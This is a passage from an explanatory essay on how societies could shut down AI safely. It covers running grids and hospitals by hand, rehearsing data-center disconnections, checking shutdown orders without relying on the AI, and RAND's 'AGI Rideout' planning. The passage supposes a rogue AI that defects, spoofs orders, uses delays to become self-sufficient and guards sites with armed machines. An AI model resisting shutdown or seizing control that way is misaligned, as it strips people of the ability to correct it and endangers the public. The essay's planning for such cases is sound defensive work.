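People can shut down AI with much less hesitation if essential services can manage without it. The standard example is the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. Hackers took over the control systems of three distribution companies and switched off about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and two months later the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still operating under constraints.

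The Ukrainian crews had switches they could work by hand and knew how to use them, and nobody attacked them on the way. A larger grid would need many more crews. The United States has roughly 55,000 substations. If each crew could visit four a day, reaching them all in three days would take about 4,600 crews. The industry employs more than 100,000 line workers, so it could possibly form that many crews, but many of these workers have never operated a substation. The crews would also need fuel and a way to coordinate so that they did not overload the grid while restoring it.

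Hospitals can return to paper, with more difficulty. When Ireland's health service discovered the 2021 attack, it switched off all its computer systems as a precaution. Staff kept treating patients, but they canceled many appointments and often worked without test results or medical histories. The service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems. A hospital that relied on AI for diagnoses could have more trouble, because paper records would not help doctors who had lost the skill of diagnosing patients themselves.

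Paying people to practice jobs that machines normally do is expensive. Utilities and hospitals could reduce the cost by running a few sites by hand for a day each year, which would also reveal missing keys, outdated instructions and broken switches. A government could also rehearse data center shutdowns by disconnecting a real site on a paper order while grid operators reduced power station output to match the drop in demand.

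Rehearsals would also teach crews how to tell whether an order is real. Business Quarter describes a survey of 1,000 British adults in which 46% had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Someone who gets an unexpected order to shut down a data center should doubt it too, and needs a way to check it without going through the AI.

Governments have only begun to plan for this. Players in RAND's exercise said that the United States had neither a response plan nor the means to carry one out. A year after RAND published their comments, three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). As voluntary advice, these practices do not give a power company's night shift the authority to disconnect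 a customer. Narayan told Parliament that Britain is still developing its plans.

The name of RAND's 2026 "AGI Rideout" strategy recalls nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping enough working to respond afterward. In a defection, a country with services it can run by hand, stored food and trusted radios could ride out the first days without choosing between surrender and a national blackout. It would have time to send inspectors, compare their reports and talk to other governments. But waiting would be a mistake if the AI was using the time to become self-sufficient. People should therefore disconnect the sites they safely can during the investigation, before the AI can surround them with armed machines.
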